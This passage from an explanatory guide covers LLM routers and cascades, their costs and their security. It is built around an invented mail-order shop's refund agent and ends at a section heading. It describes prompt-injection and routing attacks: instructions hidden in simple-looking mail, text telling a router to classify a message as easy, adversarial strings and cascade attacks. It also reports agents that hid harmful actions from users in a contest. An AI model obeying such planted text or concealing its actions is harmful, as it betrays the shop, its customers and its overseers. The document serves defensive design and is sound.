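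Other routers learn from examples. The best-known early one is RouteLLM, which Ong and colleagues released in 2024. They trained it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question, and on comparisons made by an AI judge. For each request, RouteLLM estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. If that probability is above a threshold set by the company, the request goes to the strong model. Lowering the threshold sends more requests to the strong model, which raises cost and average quality.

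*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey, gives RouteLLM's best result on a set of test conversations. RouteLLM recovered half the quality gap between GPT-4 and the cheaper Mixtral 8x7B by sending only 13.4% of requests to GPT-4. Choosing requests at random would have required sending 49%. The saving was much smaller on mathematics.

RouteLLM estimates how much the strong model would help, which is more useful than estimating difficulty. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example in which the strong model would raise the quality score from 0.79 to 0.80 on one kind of request and from 0.81 to 1.00 on another. A router that uses the strong model whenever the cheap model would score below 0.80 pays for it on the first kind, where it gains almost nothing, and leaves the second kind with the cheap model.

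A router's probabilities can be accurate on average and still be useless for choosing between models. Suppose the cheap model is right 90% of the time and the strong one 99%, and the router predicts a 90% chance of success for every message. These predictions don't identify which messages the cheap model will get wrong, so the shop would have to send 89% of its mail to the strong model to reach 98% accuracy. Before buying a router, the shop should compare it with a random split that costs the same. Elbakoury and colleagues made this comparison on 2,500 mathematics questions, using a router they had trained themselves. The router got 96.28% right and the random split 96.32%.

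### How a cascade chooses

A cascade uses more information, because it checks the cheap model's answer as well as the request. FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) established the design for commercial models. It learns from past examples which models to use and in what order. After each answer, a small language model scores the answer's reliability based on the question and the answer. If the score reaches the threshold for that step, the customer gets the answer. Otherwise, the request goes to the next model. Raising the threshold lets fewer wrong answers through but sends more requests to the expensive model.

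*FrugalGPT* reported savings of up to 98% at the accuracy of the best single model. *RLCascadeRouter* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested FrugalGPT with thirteen newer models on ten benchmarks. It averaged 66.4 points at a cost of 124.3, only slightly less than the 124.8 for GPT-5 alone, which averaged 65.1 points. Huang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and a lower threshold would presumably have saved more money at some loss of quality. Even so, the shop shouldn't expect to match savings measured on other models and tasks.

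How well a cascade works depends largely on how it checks the cheaper model's answers. Asking the model how confident it is costs little, but Moslem and Kelleher report that stated confidence is often a poor guide to correctness. Signals from inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigned to its own words, are more reliable, though customers of closed models often can't get them. For code, the cascade can run tests.

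Elbakoury and colleagues describe trials of two checks on answers from small Qwen models. One accepted an answer when a model rated its confidence at 90 or more out of 100, and 81% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The other used a fixed rule to compare the answer with the source text. It accepted only 27% of the first model's answers, but none of those were wrong. The trials used 128 different prompts and counted some badly formatted answers as errors, so the difference between the two checks matters more than the exact rates.

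The shop could use a similar rule for parcel enquiries by having a program compare the delivery date in the draft reply with the date in the order database. This would catch an invented date, but it would not show whether a customer deserves a refund. A program that checked the reply only for a valid order number would accept a reply about somebody else's order.

A good check can make a cascade more accurate than either model alone. If two models are each right half the time, independently, and the check always recognises a wrong answer, the second model correctly answers half of the requests the first one got wrong, so the cascade is right 75% of the time. In practice, the strong model is less accurate in a cascade than it is on average across all requests, because it mostly receives the hard ones.

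Elbakoury and colleagues used 1,319 school mathematics questions to test a cascade in which GPT-6 Luna answered first and GPT-6.1 Sol took over when a second call to Luna gave low confidence. Sol got 97.88% of all the questions right when used alone, but only 94.12% of those that reached it in the cascade. The cascade got 97.95% right overall, about one question more than Sol alone, at a little under half the cost. The test covered one pair of models and one kind of question with clear right answers, so it is weak evidence of how well a cascade would handle letters from customers.

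### What a cascade costs

Suppose the cheap model costs $0.08 per request and the strong one $0.40. In a cascade, every request pays for the cheap model, and a share e also pays for the strong one. Leaving out the cost of the check, the average cost per request is

0.08 + e × 0.40.

If 30% of requests escalate, this comes to $0.20, half the price of using the strong model for everything. The break-even point is 80%, where 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.40. Above that, the shop would pay less using only the strong model. A router with the same split costs less, because the shop doesn't pay for answers from the cheap model that nobody uses.

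| Share of requests that reach the strong model | Cascade | Router |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.12 | $0.112 |
| 30% | $0.20 | $0.176 |
| 50% | $0.28 | $0.24 |
| 80% | $0.40 | $0.336 |
| 100% | $0.48 | $0.40 |

The cost of checking can cancel the saving. If the check costs $0.04 per request, the cascade costs $0.24 per request at 30% escalation and breaks even at 70%. If the shop uses an expensive model to check at $0.20 per request, the cost at 30% escalation rises to $0.40 and there is no saving. In the mathematics test, the cascade was 2.2 times cheaper than Sol alone, but it would have looked 2.7 times cheaper if the cost of checking had been left out.

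Hard requests also tend to be long. If the 30% that escalate cost twice as much as the others on both models, the strong model alone averages $0.52 per request and the cascade $0.344, so the saving falls from half to about a third. The shop should therefore base its calculation on the full cost of real requests, including the ones that escalate, instead of multiplying list prices by the number of messages.

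These sums also change whenever the shop replaces one of the models. A threshold chosen for the old pair may send too many or too few requests to the strong model once prices or abilities change. Small errors in an estimate matter most near the threshold. Huang and colleagues show that an estimate can become more accurate on average and still lead to worse choices if the remaining errors put requests on the wrong side of the threshold.

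### Easy requests can be dangerous

Routers and cascades save money by estimating how hard a request is or how good an answer looks, but neither estimate measures how much harm the request could do. For example, summarising a web page is easy, so a router will usually send it to the cheapest model. If the page contains a hidden instruction, that model may be the least able to resist it.

The shop has the same problem, because a fraudster who can predict the route can choose which model to attack. "Where is my parcel?" is the easiest message the shop receives, so a fraudster who hides an instruction in one can expect the cheap model to read it. Even if the router sends only 70% of ordinary messages to that model, the fraudster can write every message to look simple. Against this attacker, the whole system is about as easy to hijack as the cheap model alone. If the cheap model is the more resistant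 one, as Claude Sonnet 5 was in coding compared with Opus 4.8, the fraudster will make the message look difficult instead.

Routers can make the wrong choice without any such effort. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested three routers trained on human preferences and two commercial ones. One of the trained routers sent all coding and mathematics to the most powerful model, even where a simpler one would have been enough, and sent jailbreak attempts to weaker models. A jailbreak prompt can look like an ordinary story or question, and the router had not been trained to send such prompts to a model that was good at refusing them.

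A company could instead train a router to send each request to the model least likely to do harm with it. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested this idea in *False Floors* and found little benefit. They trained routers on some categories of harmful request and tested them on others, since attackers will try things the router hasn't seen. In 82% to 91% of the model groups they tried, the router sent every new request to the model that had done best on the training data, which a company could have picked without a router.

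Routing is also harder in agents because the router chooses a model when it reads the user's request, before any injection arrives in a web page or search result. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that even a perfect router, if it had to choose before the injection arrived, could reduce harm by at most two percentage points on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in what an agent's tools return. This is partly because the best models already resist nearly every attack in AgentDojo, so there was little harm left to prevent. A harder benchmark might leave more harm to prevent, but the router would still have to choose without seeing the injection.

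A cascade checks the cheap model's work only after that model has finished. By then, an agent may already have paid the refund, and passing the message to the strong model won't reverse the payment. In an agent, the check therefore has to come before each action that is hard to undo. The strong model should also start from the original message. Some cascades have it improve the cheap model's draft instead, but a hijacked draft could include the fraudster's claim that a manager has approved the refund.

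### Attacks on the choice of model

An attacker can also try to manipulate the choice of model. The simplest way is to write in the message that the router should classify it as easy, which can work if the router is a language model that receives the customer's text along with its own instructions. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend basing the decision on information the application controls, such as the type of task and the customer's account. For example, the shop's program can check that a message came through the public contact form and that the agent answering it can pay refunds. The sender can't change either fact by rewording the message.

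Learned routers have subtler weaknesses. According to Moslem and Kelleher, Shafran and colleagues (2025) found short strings of text that made a router send almost any request to the expensive model. The answers stayed just as good, and a filter for unnatural text failed to catch the strings. A customer could use the strings to get the best model at the cheap model's price, or a competitor could use them to run up the operator's bill.

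A May 2026 study by Sun, Chen and Li was the first to attack a cascade as a whole. An attack on the cheap model alone often fails because the check detects the bad answer and passes the request on. The researchers therefore used a program to search for text that, when added to a request, would affect both the cheap model and the check. The attacker could change only the text of the request. In some tests, the attacker knew all the cascade's components. In others, the attacker could only send requests and observe the answers, delays or costs. The tests covered 9 datasets, 12 types of model and 33 cascades.

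At worst, the attacks cut accuracy by 84.6%, increased token use by 148.9% and more than doubled the running time. They also raised the success of jailbreaks by up to 81.4%, by keeping requests with less resistant models. These are the highest values found, so they don't show what a typical attack would achieve. An attacker is also more likely to know every component of a cascade built from open-weight models than of one built from closed services.

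The increase in cost is still plausible. In the shop's cascade, a message that escalates costs $0.48 instead of the average $0.20, or 140% more. One fraudster's letters would hardly change the bill, but someone who sent 10,000 of them through the contact form would cost the shop $4,800. A limit on messages per sender and a daily limit on calls to the strong model would cap the loss. Messages over the daily limit should wait instead of going to the cheap model, because otherwise an attacker could use up the allowance in the morning and send the fraudulent letters in the afternoon.

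The researchers argue that the weakness comes from the structure of cascades, not from mistakes in particular ones. A cheap early component controls whether the better one receives the request, so an attacker only has to fool the early one. That reasoning applies to any cascade whose check reads text written by an outsider, but it applies less to a check that compares the answer with the shop's own database.

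### Routing by the severity of failure

The shop can also choose the model by the consequences of a failure. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) compares three requests to an office assistant: rewriting a meeting note, looking up a supplier's current return policy, and carrying out an action on a customer's account. All three may be easy to put into words, but a bad meeting note wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while a wrongful action on an account may be impossible to reverse. The meeting note can go to a cheap model. The policy lookup needs an up-to-date copy of the policy more than a better model. The account action needs a check that it is authorised, and perhaps human involvement.

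Abbas and colleagues divide failures into two groups. Some have a price, such as a refund paid in error, and the company can add their expected cost to the cost of running the models. Others, such as disclosing sensitive personal data, have no agreed price, so the company sets a maximum probability for them that it must not exceed, whatever the savings elsewhere.

A target for average accuracy can't enforce such a limit. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that gets 99% of requests right but fails on every question about dangerous combinations of medicines, which make up the other 1%. A router with a 99% accuracy target could send every request to this model and still meet the target. They propose a fixed rule that always sends a protected kind of request to the model chosen for it, regardless of the router's estimate.

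The rule costs little when protected requests are rare. If one message in twenty asks for a refund, and the shop sends those straight to the strong model and the rest through the cascade at $0.20, the average cost rises from $0.20 to $0.21.

But the rule fails if the sender controls whether it applies. A fraudster may hide a refund request in a question about a parcel. The shop should base the rule on what the model can do. The cheap model can look up the status of the sender's own orders but has no access to the payment tool. If a message needs a refund, the program passes the original text to the model that does have access. A hidden instruction may still trick the cheap model into writing a strange reply, but it can't make that model issue a refund. Abbas and colleagues similarly suggest that an assistant might draft the explanation of a refund without being allowed to issue it.

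This approach depends on the company knowing in advance which failures are severe. A shop can list the tools that move money or reveal addresses, but an ordinary reply can also cause harm, for example by promising a discount the shop has to honour. The approach also depends on reserving the safer model for dangerous work. The most expensive model may not be the safer one, so the shop should choose the model for this work by comparing results on the attack messages. Abbas and colleagues support their framework with reasoning and examples, so a company that adopts it still has to measure how much harm it prevents.

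### Keeping accepted errors within a budget

Companies often set a cascade's threshold by trying a few values and keeping one that looks good. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that sets the threshold to keep a chosen kind of error within a stated limit on average. For a cascade, the error to control is an accepted error, which is a wrong answer that passes the check and reaches the customer.

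Suppose the shop allows accepted errors from the cheap model on 2% of all messages. It takes 999 past messages with known right answers, runs the cheap model and the check on them, and counts the accepted errors m at each possible threshold. In the simplest version of the method, it then uses the lowest threshold, from which every stricter one also passes, at which

(m + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) ≤ 0.02.

This allows up to 19 accepted errors. The added 1 accounts for the possibility that the next message is also an error, so the result holds for a limited sample without any assumption about how the scores behave.

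With several models in a row, the company can divide the error budget between them. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts each model's accepted wrong answers as a share of all requests. Suppose the cascade accepts one model's answers on 10 of 100 requests, and two of those answers are wrong. The model's error rate on accepted answers is 20%, but it uses only 2 percentage points of the budget. Since the cascade accepts at most one answer per request, the models' shares add up to the total.

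The procedure has three steps, each using separate data. The company works out several possible sets of thresholds, picks one, and then tests whether each model stays within its share. If any model exceeds its share, the company leaves the cascade off and uses an arrangement it chose beforehand, such as sending every request to the strong model. The test also shows which model exceeded its share.

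In the published comparison, a cascade of three models passed these tests on three benchmarks. Its rate of accepted errors was 1.3 to 2 percentage points lower than that of a version that tested only the total, and on one benchmark it cost 30% less. But the budget was 0.45, which allows a wrong accepted answer on 45% of requests, so the experiment shows that the method can work but doesn't show that these models could meet a limit a shop would accept. The count also leaves out wrong answers to requests on which every model's score was too low, even though the customer still gets the best-scoring answer.

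The guarantee depends on an assumption called exchangeability. Roughly, the new messages must come from the same source as the old ones, so that nobody could tell from the messages alone which were used to set the threshold. A new product line or the Christmas rush can break this assumption, and an attacker breaks it on purpose. The fraudster looks for messages that the cheap model gets wrong and the check accepts, and these were rare in the shop's old mail.

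Suppose the shop receives 2,000 ordinary messages a day and its cascade makes accepted errors on 2% of them, or 40. If a fraudster then adds 100 letters that all result in accepted errors, the shop has 140 in 2,100 messages, or 6.7%, although the cascade has not changed. The budget also counts every error equally, so the guarantee would be the same whether the 40 errors were clumsy replies or wrongful refunds.

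Adding known attacks to the examples helps only against similar attacks that arrive in about the same proportion. Moslem and Kelleher describe a router by Dann and colleagues (2025) with a stronger guarantee, which holds for any mixture of the kinds of request it was trained on. That guarantee would still protect the shop if refund requests suddenly doubled, but it wouldn't cover a kind of attack that was missing from the training data. An error budget is therefore useful for controlling ordinary mistakes, but the shop still needs the limits on its payment tool to protect against deliberate attacks.

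### When the provider changes the model

Sometimes the provider offers the change of model. OpenAI, for example, lets users retry a prompt on a less capable model after Sol's safeguards have blocked it. This makes sense for the provider because a weaker model gives less help to a real attacker, while an honest user still gets an answer.

The user faces a different risk. Suppose the shop's engineer asks a coding agent to examine a suspicious file, and the safeguards block the request. If the engineer retries it on a weaker model, that model reads a file that is more likely than most to contain a planted instruction. An attacker might even include text that triggers the safeguards to cause the switch to the weaker model. Whether the switch helps the attacker depends on how well the weaker model resists planted instructions.

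Bhatti and Vaddina's results support that caution. They used logged runs to estimate the effect of handing an agent's task to another model whenever the agent detected an injection. An attacker who chose wording to suit GPT-5.4 lowered that model's detection rate by 19.6 percentage points. The same attack raised or lowered the estimated harm, depending on which model took over. When the substitute is weak, detecting fewer attacks can reduce harm because fewer tasks reach the substitute. The estimate assumed that the model detected the injection before taking any action, which favours the defence.

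Outages and usage limits can also change which model answers a request. If the strong model is unavailable, the software may use the cheap one until the strong one is back. Elbakoury and colleagues report an overload test in which 26 of 151 attempts ended in unexpected errors. When the last model in a cascade failed, the system could return an earlier answer that the check had rejected. The customer would get what looked like a normal reply, with no outage visible to the shop.

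A provider that does the routing itself has its own costs to consider. Mahmood models a provider with a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and a user who can try again or give up. When the model that is cheapest for the provider isn't the best one for the user, the provider's best policy differs from the one the user would choose. If few users would cancel, the provider can gain by making the service slower, because people then use it less. This result is theoretical and assumes users know the provider's policy, so it isn't evidence that any provider does this. But it gives the shop a reason to ask who sets the threshold and whether it can require a particular model.

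The shop should record which model handled each message and run its attack tests on every model that could take over, including those it expects to use only in an emergency. For work that can move money or change files, it can turn off automatic substitution, so that a blocked or failed request waits for the chosen model or a person.

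## Weighing the saving against the added risk

After the tests, the shop's engineer has results in different units: the share of ordinary letters each model mishandles, the share of planted instructions it obeys, and a price per message. To compare the models, the shop can turn all of these into money per month:

monthly cost = tasks × (model cost + failure rate × rework cost) + hostile inputs × hijack probability × loss per hijack

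The first half is the cost of handling ordinary mail, including staff time spent fixing failures. The second half is the expected loss from attacks. A hostile input is a message written to hijack the agent, and the hijack probability is the chance that any one such message works.

### The mail agent in figures

Suppose the shop has grown and its agent now handles 100,000 messages a month. The frontier model costs $0.40 per message and fails on 6% of them. The replacement costs $0.08 and fails on 8%. Each failure takes $5 of staff time to put right. (These figures are invented, like the others in this example.) Ordinary mail then costs

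- frontier model: 100,000 × (0.40 + 0.06 × 5) = $70,000
- replacement: 100,000 × (0.08 + 0.08 × 5) = $48,000

The replacement cuts the model bill by $32,000, but staff have to deal with 2,000 more failures at $5 each, which reduces the saving to $22,000. If each failure cost $16 to fix, there would be no saving. The estimate also depends on how accurately the shop measured the failure rates. If the true gap between the two models' rates were 3.5 percentage points, the upper bound from the shop's test on 1,000 messages, the saving would be $14,500.

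Suppose that 20 of the 100,000 messages are hostile, and that each has a 0.2% chance of hijacking the frontier model and a 3% chance of hijacking the replacement. Published tests have found single-attempt rates of both sizes. A successful hijack costs the shop $50,000, perhaps in refunds on hundreds of old orders. The expected loss is 20 × 0.002 × $50,000 = $2,000 with the frontier model and 20 × 0.03 × $50,000 = $30,000 with the replacement. The added loss of $28,000 exceeds the saving, so the change would cost the shop a net $6,000 a month.

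The shop could also make a hijack less costly. Suppose its payment software stops paying once the refunds triggered by one message reach $5,000.

| | Ordinary mail | Expected loss from attacks | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, no refund limit | $70,000 | $2,000 | $72,000 |
| Replacement, no refund limit | $48,000 | $30,000 | $78,000 |
| Frontier model, refund limit | $70,000 | $200 | $70,200 |
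| Replacement, refund limit | $48,000 | $3,000 | $51,000 |

With the limit, the replacement adds $2,800 a month in expected losses, which reduces the monthly saving from $22,000 to $19,200. The break-even loss per hijack is $22,000 ÷ (20 × 0.028), or about $39,300. If the average hijack would cost more than that, the shop should keep the frontier model.

The limit is worth $1,800 a month with the frontier model and $27,000 with the replacement. If checking the genuine refunds it holds back costs $1,500 a month in staff time, the limit is worth slightly more than it costs with the frontier model and 18 times its cost with the replacement. A company that moves to a less resistant model should therefore expect to spend part of the saving on limits it didn't need before.

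A $100 cap on each refund doesn't stop a hijacked agent from paying 500 refunds of $100, so the shop also needs a cap on the total refunded per message. A fraudster could still get around both caps by sending ten messages that work, so the shop needs an alarm for when total refunds in an hour are far above normal.

Some companies instead compare models by cost per correct answer, which can favour a very weak model. Abbas and colleagues compare a system that gets 20% of requests right at $0.01 per request with one that gets 90% right at $0.10. The first costs $0.05 per correct answer and the second about $0.11. But if a correct answer is worth $1, the first yields a net $0.19 per request and the second $0.80.

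### Where the formula fails

The shop doesn't know how many hostile messages it receives. It can count the ones it catches, but a hijack that works may look like any other refund. The engineer can instead calculate how many hostile messages would cancel the saving, which is 16 a month without the refund limit and 158 with it. A shop that catches ten a month has good reason to worry that it receives at least 16, but much less reason to worry that it receives 158.

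The limit also makes the decision less sensitive to errors in the estimated hijack probability. With 20 hostile messages, the added expected loss exceeds the saving once the replacement's hijack rate passes 2.4% without the limit, or 22% with it. A test on 40 scenarios can easily show that a rate is below 22%, but it can't show that the rate is below 2.4%.

Neither number is fixed, though, because attackers do more of what works. If fraudsters discover that the new agent is easy to trick and send 200 messages a month instead of 20, the expected loss with the replacement rises to $30,000, even with the limit. With the frontier model, they would still send 20 and the expected loss would be $200, so switching would no longer save money.

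The hijack probability can also jump when someone finds a better attack. Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI agent and try to make it reveal a secret. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with written rules against revealing credentials or running commands from emails. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. By the rule of three, that puts the success rate below 0.05% for attempts of the same kind, but this bound doesn't apply to more skilled attackers. Willison was impressed by the result but still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

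Hijacks can also come in clusters. If the 20 hostile messages succeed or fail independently, the replacement has no hijacks in 54% of months and more than three in a month only about once in 31 years. But the same fraudster may send all 20, using the same trick in each. In the extreme case, either all 20 work or none do. The average loss is still $30,000 a month, but the shop now loses nothing in 97% of months and $1 million in the other 3%, or about once every three years. A large retailer could absorb a $1 million loss, but the first one might bankrupt the shop, which would then never get the later savings it expected.

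### Fixed limits for losses too large to average

Some losses shouldn't go into an average. If a hijacked agent sent the shop's whole customer file to a criminal, customers could face fraud for years and the shop might have to close. If the engineer put the cost at $3 million, the result of the calculation would depend mostly on that guess.

For such harms, the shop can use the fixed maximum probability that Abbas and colleagues propose and compare costs only among the models that stay within it. They warn that the company setting the limit benefits from a loose one. If the people a system harms cannot claim compensation, the system will seem cheap to a company that counts only its own fines and refunds. The limit should also hold for each group of customers, since an agent may be safe on average but fail much more often for people who write in another language.

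Suppose the shop accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking the customer file. With 240 hostile messages a year, each can have at most about a 4 in a million chance of causing the leak. To show that a model meets this limit, the engineer would need roughly 720,000 trials without a failure, so the shop can't rely on the choice of model to meet it. If the shop instead changes the lookup tool to return only the sender's own orders, the agent can't read the customer file, whichever model it runs on.

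### Sorting tasks by exposure

A company with dozens of AI tasks can't do all this work for each one. It can identify the tasks that need it by asking whether outsiders can write what the model reads, whether the model has access to private data, and whether it can do something irreversible.

The three properties come from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which says that an agent should have at most two of them in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision, which can be a person's approval or another reliable check. The third property covers any change to a system and any outside communication, including email, which can't be taken back once someone has read it.

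Meta wrote the rule for people designing agents, but it also helps in deciding how much evidence a replacement model needs. The table applies the rule to eight jobs at the shop. Every job also needs the ordinary task test with a non-inferiority margin.

| Outsiders write input | Private data | Irreversible action | Example | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Drafting product descriptions from the shop's catalogue | None |
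| Yes | No | No | Summarising public product reviews for staff | A small test with instructions planted in reviews |
| No | Yes | No | Writing a sales report from order totals | A check on where the data goes and who keeps it |
| No | No | Yes | Ordering stock from a list that staff maintain | About 3,000 replayed orders without a serious mistake |
| Yes | Yes | No | Drafting replies to customers for staff to send | The data check, and attack tests with many attempts per scenario |
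| Yes | No | Yes | Filling in forms on suppliers' websites, in a browser without saved logins | Attack tests, and tests for overreach |
| No | Yes | Yes | Changing the order database at the engineer's request | Tests for overwriting and overreach on a copy, and a backup the agent can't reach |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Answering customers' mail and paying refunds | The data check, adaptive attack tests and replayed refunds, plus a limit outside the model that holds when an attack succeeds |

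The first question is easy to get wrong. If the agent writing the sales report reads whole order records instead of totals, it also reads the delivery notes that customers typed, even though the report seems to use only internal data. A fraudster can leave an instruction in those notes for the agent to read later. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, a page in the documentation for a program that runs personal AI agents, warns that web pages, attachments and pasted logs can also carry instructions, even when only the owner can message the agent.

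A company can often move a task to a safer row by splitting it. One model reads the customer's letter without access to any tools, and another part of the system acts. The first model must not pass on free text, because that text could contain the planted instruction. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends passing on only fixed fields. At the shop, these could be an order number and one of five request types. A planted instruction could still make the model choose "refund" when the customer asked about a parcel, so the payment software must check that a refund is due. OpenAI says this kind of separation reduces the risk but does not remove it.

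Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. For example, an agent could search the web, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens private files. What it read on the web might still influence it, but it couldn't send the files anywhere.

The rule covers only the worst results of prompt injection. Meta says that an agent with two of the properties can still make mistakes, give wrong answers or hold more permissions than it needs. Changing the order database satisfies the rule, but a model that overwrites other people's work would be a poor choice for that job.

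### A more resistant model or tighter limits

People who build and secure agents disagree about how much the choice of model should matter. Some think any agent with tools should run on the available model most resistant to attack, while others think permissions and approval should limit the damage so well that the choice of model makes little difference.

OpenClaw's documentation supports the first view. It tells users to run the latest, highest-tier model in any agent that can use tools or access files, and accepts smaller models for chat with trusted input and no tools. Its evidence is a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks in 41 scenarios. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Haiku 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the Claude models,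 the cheaper ones were less resistant, but attacks succeeded over six times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Haiku 4.5, the cheapest Claude model tested. These results support choosing a model for its resistance to attack more than for its high price.

OpenAI's developer guide also treats the choice of model as a defence. It recommends GPT-5 or a small model, GPT-5-mini, for riskier work because they resist prompt injections better.

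The strongest argument for this view is that nobody can foresee every harmful action. A refund limit protects only refunds, while a model that recognises a planted instruction is protected against whatever the instruction asks for. Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing an agent as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

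A test by Trajectory Labs, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), adds some support. The testers ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against coding agents. GPT-5.6 Sol followed 19.03% of the attacks without OpenAI's automatic review of actions and 5.83% with it. Anthropic's latest models followed an average of 0.09% with no added safeguards. The difference between the two makers' models without safeguards was larger than the difference the review made. However, Anthropic paid for the test and published it, and OpenAI has since updated its review feature. The testers also used their own browser connection, which left out protections that either company builds into its own.

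Security agencies mostly take the second view. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely because a database has separate ways of handling commands and data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training and filters make prompt injection harder, but David C thinks they may never rule it out.

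David C compares the model to a confused deputy, a trusted assistant whom an outsider can talk into misusing its authority, and calls it "inherently confusable". Protection should come from ordinary software that limits what the model can do. He recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. For example, an agent reading a customer's letter shouldn't be able to refund another customer's order, because the letter's writer can't. He suggests that a job may not suit a language model if the company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

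The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, is stricter still. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to give each one the fewest permissions it needs. In one scenario similar to the shop, a company's support agent checks its permissions only when it starts. An attacker who takes over a connected scheduling tool can then use the agent to reach account data and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking permission again for every action. They also warn that tests of agents are still immature and only partly reflect real conditions, which weakens any case for relying on a model's score.

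The 2026 paper *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* supports the same view, arguing that agents like OpenClaw are insecure by default because they combine four things that are manageable separately: they read untrusted content, continue without asking, accept add-ons, and often have access to files and passwords. A more resistant model helps with only part of that combination.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. In tests, a 2025 email disguised as a routine meeting follow-up worked on ChatGPT half the time. Filters usually miss such messages because recognising them is like recognising a lie. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service employee whom some customers will try to deceive, and recommends placing the same controls on the agent that a company would place on that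 employee. For example, a mail-order shop would make sure that someone noticed if a new employee tried to pay out $50,000 in refunds.

A more resistant model lowers the hijack probability, and a limit lowers the loss per hijack. Because the formula multiplies the two, a resistant model saves less when a limit is in place. For the shop, it avoids $28,000 a month in losses without the refund limit, but only $2,800 with it. The second view is therefore right about refunds, as long as the limit holds. But the refund limit doesn't reduce the harm if the agent emails a customer's address to a violent former partner. Where a company can't tightly limit the harm, resistance should count for more than price.

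OpenClaw makes the clearest case for choosing a better model, but it doesn't advise relying on the model alone. It recommends keeping sandboxes and approvals to guard against any damage the user couldn't accept, and says that adaptive attackers have broken leading defences more than 80% of the time.

### How well human approval works

Both views often fall back on having a person approve dangerous actions, but the best available evidence suggests that people do this badly when they have to do it often.

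Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They knew they were in a study of coding, but not what it measured. Once in each session, the firm replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 of the testers (13.6%) rejected. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

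Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). People rejected only six of the commands it missed, so adding human review would have raised the share blocked in this test to just 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the classifier, and the testers' mistakes couldn't hurt them or their employer. People may take more care with their own systems. However, Anthropic's usage data are consistent with the test results. Users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are presumably harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.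 He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides some independent evidence about approval. It examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't include enough information for the user to decide. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. People mostly write such reports when something has gone wrong, so these numbers show how approval fails but don't measure how often it does.

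The shop can include in the formula the share of fraudulent refunds that its approval step catches. If someone has to approve every refund but catches only 13.6% of the fraudulent ones, the added loss without a refund limit falls from $28,000 to about $24,200, and switching to the replacement still loses money. If they catch 89%, the added loss falls to about $3,100 and the switch saves money, before counting the cost of checking. These catch rates come from coding and may not apply to refunds, but they show that approval prevents little loss when the approver doesn't read what they are approving.

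Approval probably works better when requests are rare and meaningful. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than danger, but they show that people do read plans. The self-driving company Nuro cut the number of requests by having a small model check each action. The model approved the routine 90% automatically and sent sensitive actions to a person, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. The security agencies say the system's designers should decide which actions need approval, based on each action's impact, likelihood and reversibility. If the agent decided, an attacker who hijacked it could skip the approval.

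If one message in twenty asks for a refund, the shop gets about 170 refund requests a day, too many for staff to keep reading carefully. If the payment software checks ownership and earlier refunds, and sends staff only the refunds above $100, they might have just eight to review each day. The approval screen should take the amount, the order and the sender's refund history directly from the shop's database rather than from a summary written by the agent, because a hijacked agent would repeat the fraudster's false claims. The engineer can occasionally add a fraudulent test request to the queue, with the payment disabled, to measure how many the staff catch.

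## Switching over, rolling back and noticing unannounced changes

Suppose the shop has put its refund limit in place and decided to move the mail agent to the cheaper model. The engineer could switch all the mail at once by changing the model's name, or move it in stages. Moving in stages delays a saving of about $4,400 a week, but any fault the tests missed then appears while the replacement can do little harm.

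### Moving in stages

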